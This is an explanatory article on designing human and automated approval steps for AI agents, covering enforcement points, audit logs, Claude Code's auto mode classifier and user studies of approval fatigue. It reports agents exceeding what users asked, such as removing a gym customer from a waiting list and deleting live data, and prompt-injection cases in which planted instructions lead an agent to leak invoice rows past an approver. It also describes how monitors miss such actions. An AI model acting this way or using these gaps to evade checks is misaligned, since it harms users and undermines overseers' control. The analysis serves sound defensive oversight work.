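# Human approval steps for AI agents: making them quick to pass, hard to bypass and hard to hide from

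## What an approval step consists of and how to judge one

An approval step is a point in a workflow where a proposed action waits for a decision before it can take effect. Offices used approval steps long before computers, for example by requiring a second signature on a cheque. AI agents have made designing them a software problem. An agent is a program built around an AI model, usually a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps and acts through other software. It may run commands, send email, pay invoices or write to a database.

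*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), written by six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, distinguishes generative AI, which makes text or images for people to use, from agents, which can carry out actions themselves. A mistake in a drafted letter usually does no harm until somebody sends it, so a person reading the draft can catch it first, but a wrong command may do damage before anyone reads it. In August 2026 ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period, and had taken another customer off a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted the next day that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the assistant could not undo it.

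### The five parts

Suppose a company lets an agent maintain its customer database. The agent finds a column of old telephone numbers that a newer column seems to have replaced and prepares to delete the old one.

The approval step starts with a proposal that specifies the exact action: the command, the table and column, the database (the live one, not a test copy), and the account that will run the command. "Tidy up the phone numbers" is too vague, because dozens of commands fit that description and the approver cannot know which one will run.

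The proposal comes with evidence to help someone judge it quickly. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, lists a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of what the agent has done so far. The agent's reasoning is probably the weakest of these, since an agent that has misunderstood the database will still give a fluent explanation. A trial run on a copy of the database is better evidence. Here it might show that 41,000 customers have a number in the old column and nothing in the new one. A list of the programs that still read the old column, a recent backup and the time a restore takes would also help.

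A person, the approver, then accepts the proposal, refuses it or sends it back. With 41,000 numbers at stake, sending it back looks right. In some systems an automated check decides instead of a person.

A decision has no force without an enforcement point, the component that allows or blocks an action whatever the agent tries to do. In the example, the agent's own password lets it read the database but not change its structure. A separate service holds the stronger password and runs the command only if it has an approval for exactly that command. Engineers call this last condition binding, and it means the approval is void if the command changes. One arrangement in AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* is similar. The workflow pauses and sends a token to an approval application, where the reviewer decides. The workflow moves on only after the application, which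 holds the credentials, returns the token marked as a success or a failure.

The last part is an audit log, which records the proposal, the decision and the effect for later checking. AWS wants it to include the reviewer's identity, the times of the request and the answer, and any escalation to someone else. The database keeps its own log of structural changes. The company can compare the two logs and match every recorded effect to an approval, a process called reconciliation, to find any deletion without one.

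### Four measures

The first measure is how long approval takes, which includes both the time an approver spends on a proposal and the time the proposal waits in a queue. The two can differ greatly, since a thirty-second decision can easily come with a two-hour wait.

The second is the catch rate, the share of harmful proposals that the approval step stops. This number is misleading without the share of sound proposals that the step refuses, because an approver who refuses everything scores 100%.

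The third is how hard it is to bypass the step, that is, to make an action take effect without the approval it required. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial paper from 1975, discuss a similar quantity called "work factor", which compares the effort of getting around a mechanism with the resources of a potential attacker. Their example is a four-letter password. There are 456,976 of these, which is plenty against a person typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second needs less than half a second. They also warn that work factor can't be calculated this way for many mechanisms, because people defeat them indirectly, for instance by finding a programming error. For an approval step, the practical substitute is a list of the people and programs that can change the live database without passing the enforcement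 point, and what each would need in order to do it.

The fourth measure is how likely someone is to notice a bypass. Saltzer and Schroeder compare this kind of protection to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get in but the damage to the cabinet will reveal the theft. They thought the idea applied poorly to computers, because a clever intruder can repair both the damage and the records. That is why the Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person approve any request to delete log entries. A tamper-evident log goes further because its design exposes any altered or deleted entry. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates.

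### How the measures pull against each other

An example with invented figures shows the conflict. Suppose agents at a company make 200 proposals a day, of which two are harmful. An approver who spends 30 seconds on each one needs 100 minutes a day. If fixed rules instead let 190 proposals through and the approver spends five minutes on each of the other ten, the work takes 50 minutes. Assume that an approver catches 40% of the harmful proposals they see in a 30-second look and 90% in a five-minute look, and wrongly refuses 5% of sound ones either way.

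| | Approver sees all 200 | Approver sees 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Approver's time per day | 100 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Harmful proposals stopped, of 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 if the rules pass on both; 0.9 if they pass on one |
| Sound proposals refused | 9.9 | under 0.5 |

The shorter list looks better on every row, but the middle row depends on the rules that decide which proposals reach the approver. The overall catch rate is the share of harmful proposals that reach the approver, multiplied by the share of those that the approver stops. With these figures, the rules must send the approver more than about 44% of the harmful proposals (0.4 divided by 0.9) for the shorter list to catch more than the long one. If they send fewer, approval is faster but less safe, and the company may not know it.

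In the bottom row, the approver who sees everything refuses about 10.7 proposals a day, but only 0.8 of those refusals are right, roughly one in thirteen. Colleagues will complain about the wrong ones, and the approver's easy response is to rubber-stamp proposals, approving them without examining them. AWS warns that sending every action to a person leads to this, and *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) calls the same danger "approval fatigue". Neither gives a figure, though measurements exist for the permission prompts of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An approver who clicks "yes" after three seconds gets through 200 proposals in ten minutes, so a company that tracked only time would see its best result when the approval step had stopped working.

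Delay also makes people more likely to bypass approval. If the approver checks the queue once an hour, a proposal waits half an hour on average, and a job that needs ten approvals in sequence loses five hours. An engineer who has the database password can delete the column by hand in a minute, and on a busy afternoon may well do so. If the company took that password away from everyone, nobody could repair the database while the approver sleeps. Many organisations therefore keep an emergency override, which lets people act without prior approval but requires them to give a reason and alerts others. The override deliberately makes it easier to act without approval and relies on the fourth measure to compensate.

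### Which actions should wait

Deciding which proposals a person must review deserves as much care as the review itself. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility.

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state in time and without too much expense or effort. Adding an empty column to the customer table is usually reversible. Deleting a column that holds data is reversible only if a good backup exists, and even then restoring last night's copy may lose the numbers added today. Reversibility therefore depends on the circumstances as much as on the command, and a company can sometimes move an action into a safer class by taking a backup first. Other people can also make an action irreversible. Sending an email cannot be undone once the recipient has read it. The gym could perhaps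 have put the customer back on the waiting list, but if somebody else had already taken the place in the class, that would not have given the customer a place.

AWS sorts actions by risk. Low-risk, reversible actions run freely. Medium-risk actions run, but an operator is notified. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. In the running example, the agent could read the table's structure and experiment on a copy without asking. It could add an empty column and tell the database team, but it would need approval before deleting anything from the live database. Notifying an operator protects very little unless the operator can still undo the action.

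The middle category is the least settled. AWS's guidance on critical decisions offers a stricter baseline, in which reading needs no approval but even a low-risk change needs one reviewer. Huang and Zhou sort actions in sequence. Rules that forbid dangerous actions come first and take absolute priority, then come rules that let low-risk actions through, and everything else goes to a person, including actions nobody anticipated. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, describe two alternatives to approval in advance. A person can review the results afterwards, which suits only reversible actions, or the agent can run alone until a warning sign, such as sensitive data or low confidence, makes it stop and ask.

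The Australian Signals Directorate wants designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when an action needs approval. AWS warns against giving a language model the final decision, because hidden text in a customer record could convince it that a deletion is routine maintenance. AWS recommends fixed rules that consider the type of action, its target, and circumstances such as the time of day or an unusual number of requests. Counting requests helps catch harm that could be missed by checking each action separately. Deleting one customer's number may be harmless, but 41,000 such deletions in a row amount to deleting the column.

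The six agencies are more cautious than any of these schemes, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice strictly would have few deletions to approve.

### Three older principles

Good sorting improves the first two measures. The useful ideas about bypasses come from computer security and accounting and are decades older than AI agents.

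#### Every access passes the check

In 1972 the United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) proposed a "reference monitor" that would check every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. He required that nobody be able to tamper with the monitor, that it always run, and that it be small enough to test completely.

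The HIS 635, a computer of the time that ran the GCOS III operating system, failed all three requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that confinement while it worked on the user's behalf, so the check did not always run. If the operating system itself counts as the check, then the check consisted of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely, and several teams had already broken into it. Anderson drew a general rule from the second requirement: any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standards. In the example, the rule applies to a nightly maintenance job with its own password to the customer database, and to the administrator's console. The third requirement suggests that a large language model makes a poor enforcement point, since nobody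 can test one completely, though it may still be useful for advising a simpler enforcement point.

Saltzer and Schroeder named the principle complete mediation and extended it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when people tend to switch checks off. They also asked designers to be sceptical of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because permissions change. The Australian Signals Directorate describes this problem in a customer-support agent that relies on remembered permissions. An attacker who takes over one of its components can use account functions that should need a fresh check each time. "Always allow this" approvals raise the same issue. AWS accepts them for routine operations if each covers one specific command, pattern of parameters or resource, and can be revoked. Approving all future deletions, whatever their target, would end oversight of deletions.

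#### Separation of duties

The practice of dividing a transaction among several people comes from bookkeeping. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) reprints the 1987 paper in which David Clark and David Wilson applied it to computers. In their example of a purchase, one person authorises the order, another records the arrival of the goods, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorises payment. Someone who controlled all four steps could order from a fictitious company and pay it, and the books would still balance. Only a check of the warehouse would show that nothing had arrived. Clark and Wilson's most basic rule is that whoever creates or certifies a type of transaction may not also execute it. The equivalent for agents is that whoever makes a proposal cannot approve it.

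Clark and Wilson acknowledged that the method fails if the people involved conspire, though choosing them at random makes a conspiracy riskier. In later comments in the same volume, they pointed out that it is hard for a computer system to detect when two accounts belong to one person. Agents make this problem common. If an agent works under an engineer's account and can also press the "approve" button there, the log will record the agent's approval as the engineer's. Using a second agent as approver helps less than it seems to if both run on the same model and miss the same problems. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts approval by several agents for actions of moderate stakes, but adds a human for high-stakes ones.

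Clark and Wilson also saw the periodic audit as a further separation. Firms balance their books once a year even when their daily controls are good, so a fraudster has to defeat two procedures to stay hidden. Reconciliation adds a second check to an approval step in the same way.

#### Refusal by default

Saltzer and Schroeder, who credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965, held that a system should deny access by default and list the conditions that permit it. They reasoned that designers will make mistakes. A mistake in a list of what is permitted tends to block something legitimate, and the person refused soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of what is forbidden tends to let something through, perhaps without anyone ever finding out.

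For an approval step, the principle applies whenever a check gives no answer, whether because the approver is on holiday, the rule service has crashed, or no rule mentions the type of action the agent proposes. In each case the column stays where it is. This delays the agent, and AWS counts an approval workflow without a time limit as a design error because the agent may stall for ever. It suggests that an unanswered request go to a second reviewer, and that the system typically block the action if nobody responds. But if the agent has found that the customer database is leaking and proposes to disconnect it, blocking the action leaves the leak open, so the company has to decide in advance which actions are safe to take when no one answers.

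## Claude Code's permission prompts and the automated check that replaced them

Anthropic's Claude Code, which works on a programmer's own files, at first required approval by default for nearly every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) and every file change. The programmer who wanted the work finished also had to decide whether each step was safe, often dozens or hundreds of times a day.

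Users who tired of the prompts could confine the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, but that took effort to configure and broke whenever a task needed the network. They could also turn off all prompts by starting Claude Code with an option called "dangerously skip permissions". Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), published on 24 March, introduced a third choice as a research preview. In auto mode, an automated check approves or blocks the agent's actions while the user does something else. All users had access by July, and on 14 August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

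Aleinikov (2026) noted in *Claude Code Modes Compared* in late September that auto mode had become the default from version 2.1.283. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, that version dropped the default's earlier restriction to certain plans for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would get the same default the following week on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users can still choose manual approval, which the documentation recommends for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

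### How the check decides

Most actions never reach the check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file reads, file searches and actions the user has already allowed with a narrow rule all skip it. Edits inside the project folder skip it too, because the user can inspect and undo them with version control. Everything else goes to the check, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

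The check is a second language model. It receives the user's messages and the exact actions the agent has proposed. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because a fluent one might lead the check to a bad decision, and removes the results of earlier actions because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions, an attack called prompt injection. A separate program scans incoming text for such instructions and warns the agent. Removing the results also removes information the check may need. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the check does not have the listing that shows whose job that is.

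The check works in two passes. The first pass gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. A second pass runs only if the first one blocks, and it reviews the same material but reasons before answering. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The first pass wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and the second reduced that to 0.4%.

The second pass also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true figure after the second pass could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission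 to overwrite the history of a shared project.

The check has more than twenty default rules for what to block, such as mass deletion, disabling logs, or running code copied from a stranger. It compares an action with these rules, then with a short list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for. In one case inside Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the check blocked Claude when it tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account.

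Some actions stay blocked even if the user asks for them. Anthropic says in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that it designed the check never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or type the command themselves, and organisations can add other prohibitions. The check can still fail, because a model has to recognise that an action sends data out. In the March tests, it missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts. A few protections apply in every mode, including a prompt before Claude Code deletes folders it recognises as critical.

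When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to just one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code hands the decisions back to the user, or stops if it is running unattended.

### What users did with the prompts

Anthropic defended the change with data showing that its users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because a perfect approver would also approve 97% of prompts if that share concerned harmless commands. Anthropic compares it with how users respond when Claude presents a plan for approval before starting work. They reject 39% of those plans. The contrast suggests that people do object when the question seems worth their time, although they may reject a plan because they want a different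 design rather than because they see a danger.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had a standing rule in their settings files that allowed some shell commands without a prompt. By Anthropic's count, 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command that starts with the name of a programming language such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere as easily as a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. These users kept the approval step in name but removed most of its checks. While auto mode is on, it ignores the broadest of these rules because they would let the riskiest commands skip the automated check.

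*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about AI agents and traces 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 of those, the user had allowed all actions in advance. Users also commonly complained that the prompts gave them too little information to judge by.

### The study of 1,053 testers

To measure the catch rate directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they believed was a coding study. The testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command could not run, because only the displayed text had changed.

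The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused the command about 17% of the time when it came early in a session and about 5% of the time when they had already answered 50 or more prompts, while the check's block rate stayed flat.

The drop from 17% to 5% is probably mostly due to fatigue. But unless the researchers chose the moment at random, some of it could reflect which testers got that far, since a person who reads nothing reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner. The 17% matters more. Five out of six testers approved a clearly dangerous command when they had hardly begun, so fatigue doesn't explain most of the failure.

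Reviewers show a similar drift over months of ordinary work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents for open-source projects, covering 11,429 reviews. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of a reviewer's reviews to 42.4% in the last, while comments per review fell by 22%. Over the same period, the approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell. The agents' code may have improved, which would make approving more of it reasonable, but Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly.

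### What a person adds to the check

Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The other cells can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company keeps both the person and the automated check, and lets an action run only when both agree, together they stop 943 commands, or 89.6%, against 89.0% for the check alone. The person adds about half a percentage point but has to answer every prompt that the check lets through.

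Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check wrongly allowed. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the check's, so the commands that fooled the check apparently tended to fool people too.

The order of the two matters far more. If the company instead asks the user whether to overrule each block, the catch rate falls to 137 in 1,053, or 13%, because the testers approved 85% of what the check had blocked. Claude Code's fallback after three or twenty blocks is uncomfortably close to this arrangement. A user who has just seen several blocks may well read the next prompt more carefully than these testers did, but the study does not measure that.

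### How far the evidence carries

Anthropic was studying its own product and had reasons to want this result, since by its own count business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. If the people who chose the dangerous commands also knew the block rules well, they may have tested what the rules already covered. A command inserted into a session without any lead-up is also fairly easy to catch with a check for whether the user requested the action. The 52 real cases from March are closer to the harder problem of catching an agent that has drifted from a legitimate task.

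The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose by clicking "yes". Programmers protecting their own databases would surely catch more dangerous commands than the testers did, but they would have to catch six and a half times as many to match the check, and ownership alone seems unlikely to make that much difference. The study also does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which a fair comparison needs.

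Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

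This is weaker evidence than the tester study because flagged sessions are not a random sample. If each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode, Anthropic's percentages would give 63 seriously harmful manual sessions and 72 in auto mode. Auto mode would then look safer among flagged sessions but be slightly worse overall. These counts are invented, but nobody can rule out this pattern without the real ones. People also choose their mode. If they go back to manual approval for work on live systems, as the documentation advises, serious accidents will be concentrated in manual mode however good the approver is.

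Outsiders did some of the testing. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Anthropic improved the check in response, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on a mixture of attacks, including some Anthropic had never seen. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. That result is weak evidence that the check works, because only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no check. The benefit of a check is clearer when the model itself is easier to fool. In the same test, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's own automated reviewer, which the company has since updated.

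### Commands the check cannot judge

The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. He objected that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. In his example, an agent follows a software package's instructions to download some model files before running the tests. The download command looks ordinary but runs a second package that steals data, and Willison could not see how any version of auto mode would protect against that.

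In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks to test a similar problem. In each task, a harmless-looking command runs a tool that deletes or overwrites a protected file. With auto mode on, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. Harm fell to 6.9% when they replaced the built-in check with one that first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and judges what it changed. Both versions used the same OpenAI model as the check, so 62.7% is not the rate for the product as Anthropic ships it. The comparison still supports Willison, because a stronger model reading the same command text would not learn what the tool does. A trial run cannot undo a message that has left the computer, so Wu and colleagues cut off network access during these runs.

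Ambiguous requests cause a different kind of miss. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used 128 deliberately vague maintenance tasks. In one, the user asks for the deletion of old experiment files without saying whose, and the answer key permits deleting only the user's own. Claude Code's check approved 13 of the 24 actions that went too far (54%) and blocked 19 of the 52 that were fine (37%), so it barely distinguished between the two. Its decisions also varied from run to run. When the researchers submitted the same 24 actions again, the check approved 10 one time and 16 another.

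Much of this happened because the check lacked information. Across the three products in the study, 132 of the 143 excessive actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so no approver could have applied it. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating which owner, environment and component the task covered, the misses on Claude Code's 24 actions fell from 16 to 2, and wrongly blocked actions fell from 42% to 2%. When Claude Code repeated the whole tasks with that sentence, it proposed no excessive actions. Stating clearly what the agent may touch helped more in this study than using a stronger checking model, although the sentences came from the answer key and so were more complete than a busy user's would be.

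Willison prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, and some of its customers do. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer interviews published by Anthropic, describes a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on live systems and verifies each action by hand. Engineers at two other companies want to approve anything Claude sends to another person.

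People in the tester study caught 13.6%, so the advice makes sense only if someone who deliberately switches to manual review for an hour of risky work reads far more carefully than someone answering prompts all day. That seems likely, but Anthropic's study did not measure it.

### Asking less often

Anthropic responded to rubber-stamping by replacing the human approver with an automated check. A company can also ask its approvers less often, try to keep them alert, or combine all three approaches.

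The case for asking less often has a simple mathematical form in Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. Turan assumes that a reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first *C* reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. The probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action at the *n*th review is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

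Suppose a reviewer has a capacity of 25 reviews and an attacker hides one malicious action behind 50 routine ones. If the policy sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the malicious action comes 45th, after 44 routine reviews. That is 20 past capacity, so reliability falls to 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6 and the attack succeeds 40% of the time. If the policy sends only 26% of routine actions, the reviewer has done 13 reviews and is still within capacity when the malicious action arrives, provided the policy sends it on.

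That proviso matters because a policy that asks about fewer actions also sends fewer dangerous ones to the reviewer. Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions, most of them chosen to be difficult. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent.

Turan states that all of this is a simulation, and no human reviewer took part. The conclusion that more oversight can be less safe follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Turan also assumes that reviewers start out perfect, but the testers in Anthropic's data began at about 17%, so asking them less often would at best have kept them at that level.

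Reducing the number of prompts therefore probably needs to go together with asking better questions, as the 39% rejection rate for plans suggests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests letting the agent finish a logical unit of work, if it is reversible, and then showing the reviewer all its changes together. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built his own filter, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person over Slack. He shelved it when Anthropic released auto mode.

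### Keeping approvers alert

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an automated system weakens the skills needed to oversee it, because people get less practice at stepping in as the system improves. They recommend enforced breaks, rotating people between tasks, and regular work without AI so that reviewers still understand what they are approving. They also recommend deliberately slowing reviewers down at important moments, for instance by asking them to write down their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation.

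They recommend that the person who oversees an agent should not be someone who benefits when it gets approval. Manual approval in Claude Code was weak in this respect, because a programmer answering prompts about their own task always benefits. This is separation of duties again, and an individual user has nobody to divide the duties with, which is a point in favour of an automated check.

Most of these ideas come from older research on automation, and the paper does not test them on people who approve agents' commands. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI, so if a company slows down every prompt to make people think, more users may switch the prompts off.

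### Planted test cases

A company can test its own approvers by repeating Anthropic's experiment on a small scale. It slips harmful proposals into the normal queue and records how many the approvers refuse. Mitchell and colleagues call such a planted error a canary. Because the company knows the right answers in advance, the test gives a direct estimate of the catch rate, which approval rates and review times do not.

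The enforcement point has to block a planted proposal even if the approver accepts it, or the test will cause the accident it was meant to prevent. Anthropic avoided this problem by changing only the on-screen text. The audit log should eventually mark the proposal as a test, so that reconciliation does not find an approval with no matching effect. Some planted proposals should be sound but look alarming, so that the test also measures wrong refusals.

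A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often an approver refuses planted proposals. If the approver refuses 12 of 20, the estimate is 60%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 39% to 78%. With 120 of 200, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%. A team that receives few proposals may need to pool results over months, which makes a sudden decline hard to spot.

Where an automated check comes first, the company needs to plant cases at two points. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues for measuring the whole chain, meaning how many problems the monitors and people catch between them, after allowing for gaps in automated monitoring and failures by either. The company can measure this by planting cases ahead of the check. But a check that blocks 89% of those cases passes only 11 of every 100 on to the person, which is too few to show much about how well the person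 does. To measure that, the company has to place some cases directly in front of the person.

The choice of test cases matters as much as the number. A command that erases a whole disk tests only whether the approver is paying attention. A deletion that fits the task but removes a colleague's files is closer to the mistakes agents make. The company's own record of near misses is a good source of such cases.

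Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving approvers a break, a different task or retraining when they miss a canary (a planted case). They warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to become less useful once people have a reason to aim for it. An approver whose bonus depends on catching planted cases will learn to recognize them.

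## An experiment on what approvers are shown

Some harmful proposals would get past even an alert approver, because nothing in the proposed action looks wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent reads a vendor's note that contains planted instructions, follows them, and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Later it asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

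An approver who checks this request will find nothing wrong with it, because the agent may send files, the auditor is a permitted recipient, and report.csv is a natural name for a list of totals. To see the problem, the approver has to connect the attachment with the copying several steps earlier and with the restriction the user stated at the start. Rules that sort proposals by action type and target would miss it too, since they would classify this as a routine message to a known contact.

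In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues published an experiment on whether a better screen helps. Eighty people each used one of four screens and together made 960 approval decisions.

### The four screens

The first screen was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact details, such as the tool, the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a complete log of the agent's steps in chronological order. The fourth, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third in a different arrangement.

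That arrangement follows four design principles. The user's restriction appears word for word at the top, so the approver doesn't have to remember it. The details of the pending action come from a separate recorder, never from the agent's description, and the system checks again if they change after the review. A short statement directly above the buttons combines the action with its history: the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows", and sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. The approver can open the log entries that support the statement, and any gaps in the evidence are marked.

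The statement never calls the action a violation. With a verdict on the screen, the experiment would mostly have measured whether people obey verdicts.

The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, 20 for each screen. After two practice rounds, each judged six harmful and six sound proposals involving email and calendars, shared documents or purchasing. Some proposals came at the end of workflows of up to 12 steps.

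### More information and better arrangement

| Screen | Harmful proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Median time | Workload score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| With instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Same facts, rearranged | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

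Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Between the first screen and the third, harmful approvals fell from 66 to 39 out of 120, while the typical decision took 22 seconds longer and felt much more demanding.

Rearranging the same facts reduced harmful approvals further, from 39 to 29, and saved about five seconds. After adjusting for differences between participants and between scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the new arrangement reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the arrangement may have made no difference to harmful approvals. The gap of ten approvals is also small, since two participants together judged twelve harmful proposals. If the estimate stayed the same, the study would need roughly 45 people per screen for the interval to exclude zero.

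With each richer screen, people also refused slightly more sound proposals. On all four screens, they refused harmful proposals 5.3 to 5.7 times as often as sound ones. This steady ratio is a good sign, because it would have fallen if the richer screens had only made people more suspicious. But half of the proposals in the experiment were harmful. If only one in a hundred were, about one refusal in twenty would be correct on any of the four screens.

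The catch rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work. Even with the conventional prompt, participants refused 45% of the harmful proposals, compared with 13.6% for the testers using Claude Code. The experiment's participants had nothing to do except review, they made only a dozen decisions, and so many of the proposals were harmful that they had little chance to get into the habit of approving everything.

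### Where the best screen failed

When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 harmful proposals with the log and 7 of 30 with the rearranged screen. For example, an agent might paste the invoice rows into a spreadsheet, copy part of it into a document and export the document for the auditor. One sentence may be too short to make such a chain clear, and Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation instead. Workflow length alone did not cancel the benefit of the rearranged screen. In the 12-step workflows, participants approved 20 of 60 harmful proposals with the log and 13 of 60 with the rearranged screen. These groups are small and overlap, so the differences between them are only suggestive.

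The other failures are harder to attribute to the screen's design. In 22 more cases, a participant approved a harmful proposal even though the restriction and a correct description of the consequence were on the same screen.

### The monitor behind the screen

The statements in the experiment were always correct. A working product would need a monitor to produce them, and approvers would not see any consequence the monitor missed.

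Hossain and colleagues built one that tracks where each file came from. When the agent writes a new file, the monitor attaches to it the ancestry of everything the agent used to make it:

ancestry(new file) ⊇ ancestry(input 1) ∪ … ∪ ancestry(input *k*)

In the example, the raw invoice rows are an ancestor of report.csv, whatever the agent calls the file. Ancestry alone can't show whether the agent broke the user's restriction, because a legitimate file of totals also descends from those rows. The monitor therefore also has to compare how the agent made the file with the restriction. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if its records are incomplete, "unknown".

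On 120 harmful test cases, the monitor flagged 107 (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alarms on 120 sound cases. When it blocked violations and unknowns without asking anyone, the number of runs with forbidden effects fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer sound jobs. Both agents ran on small models, and the attacks were scripted.

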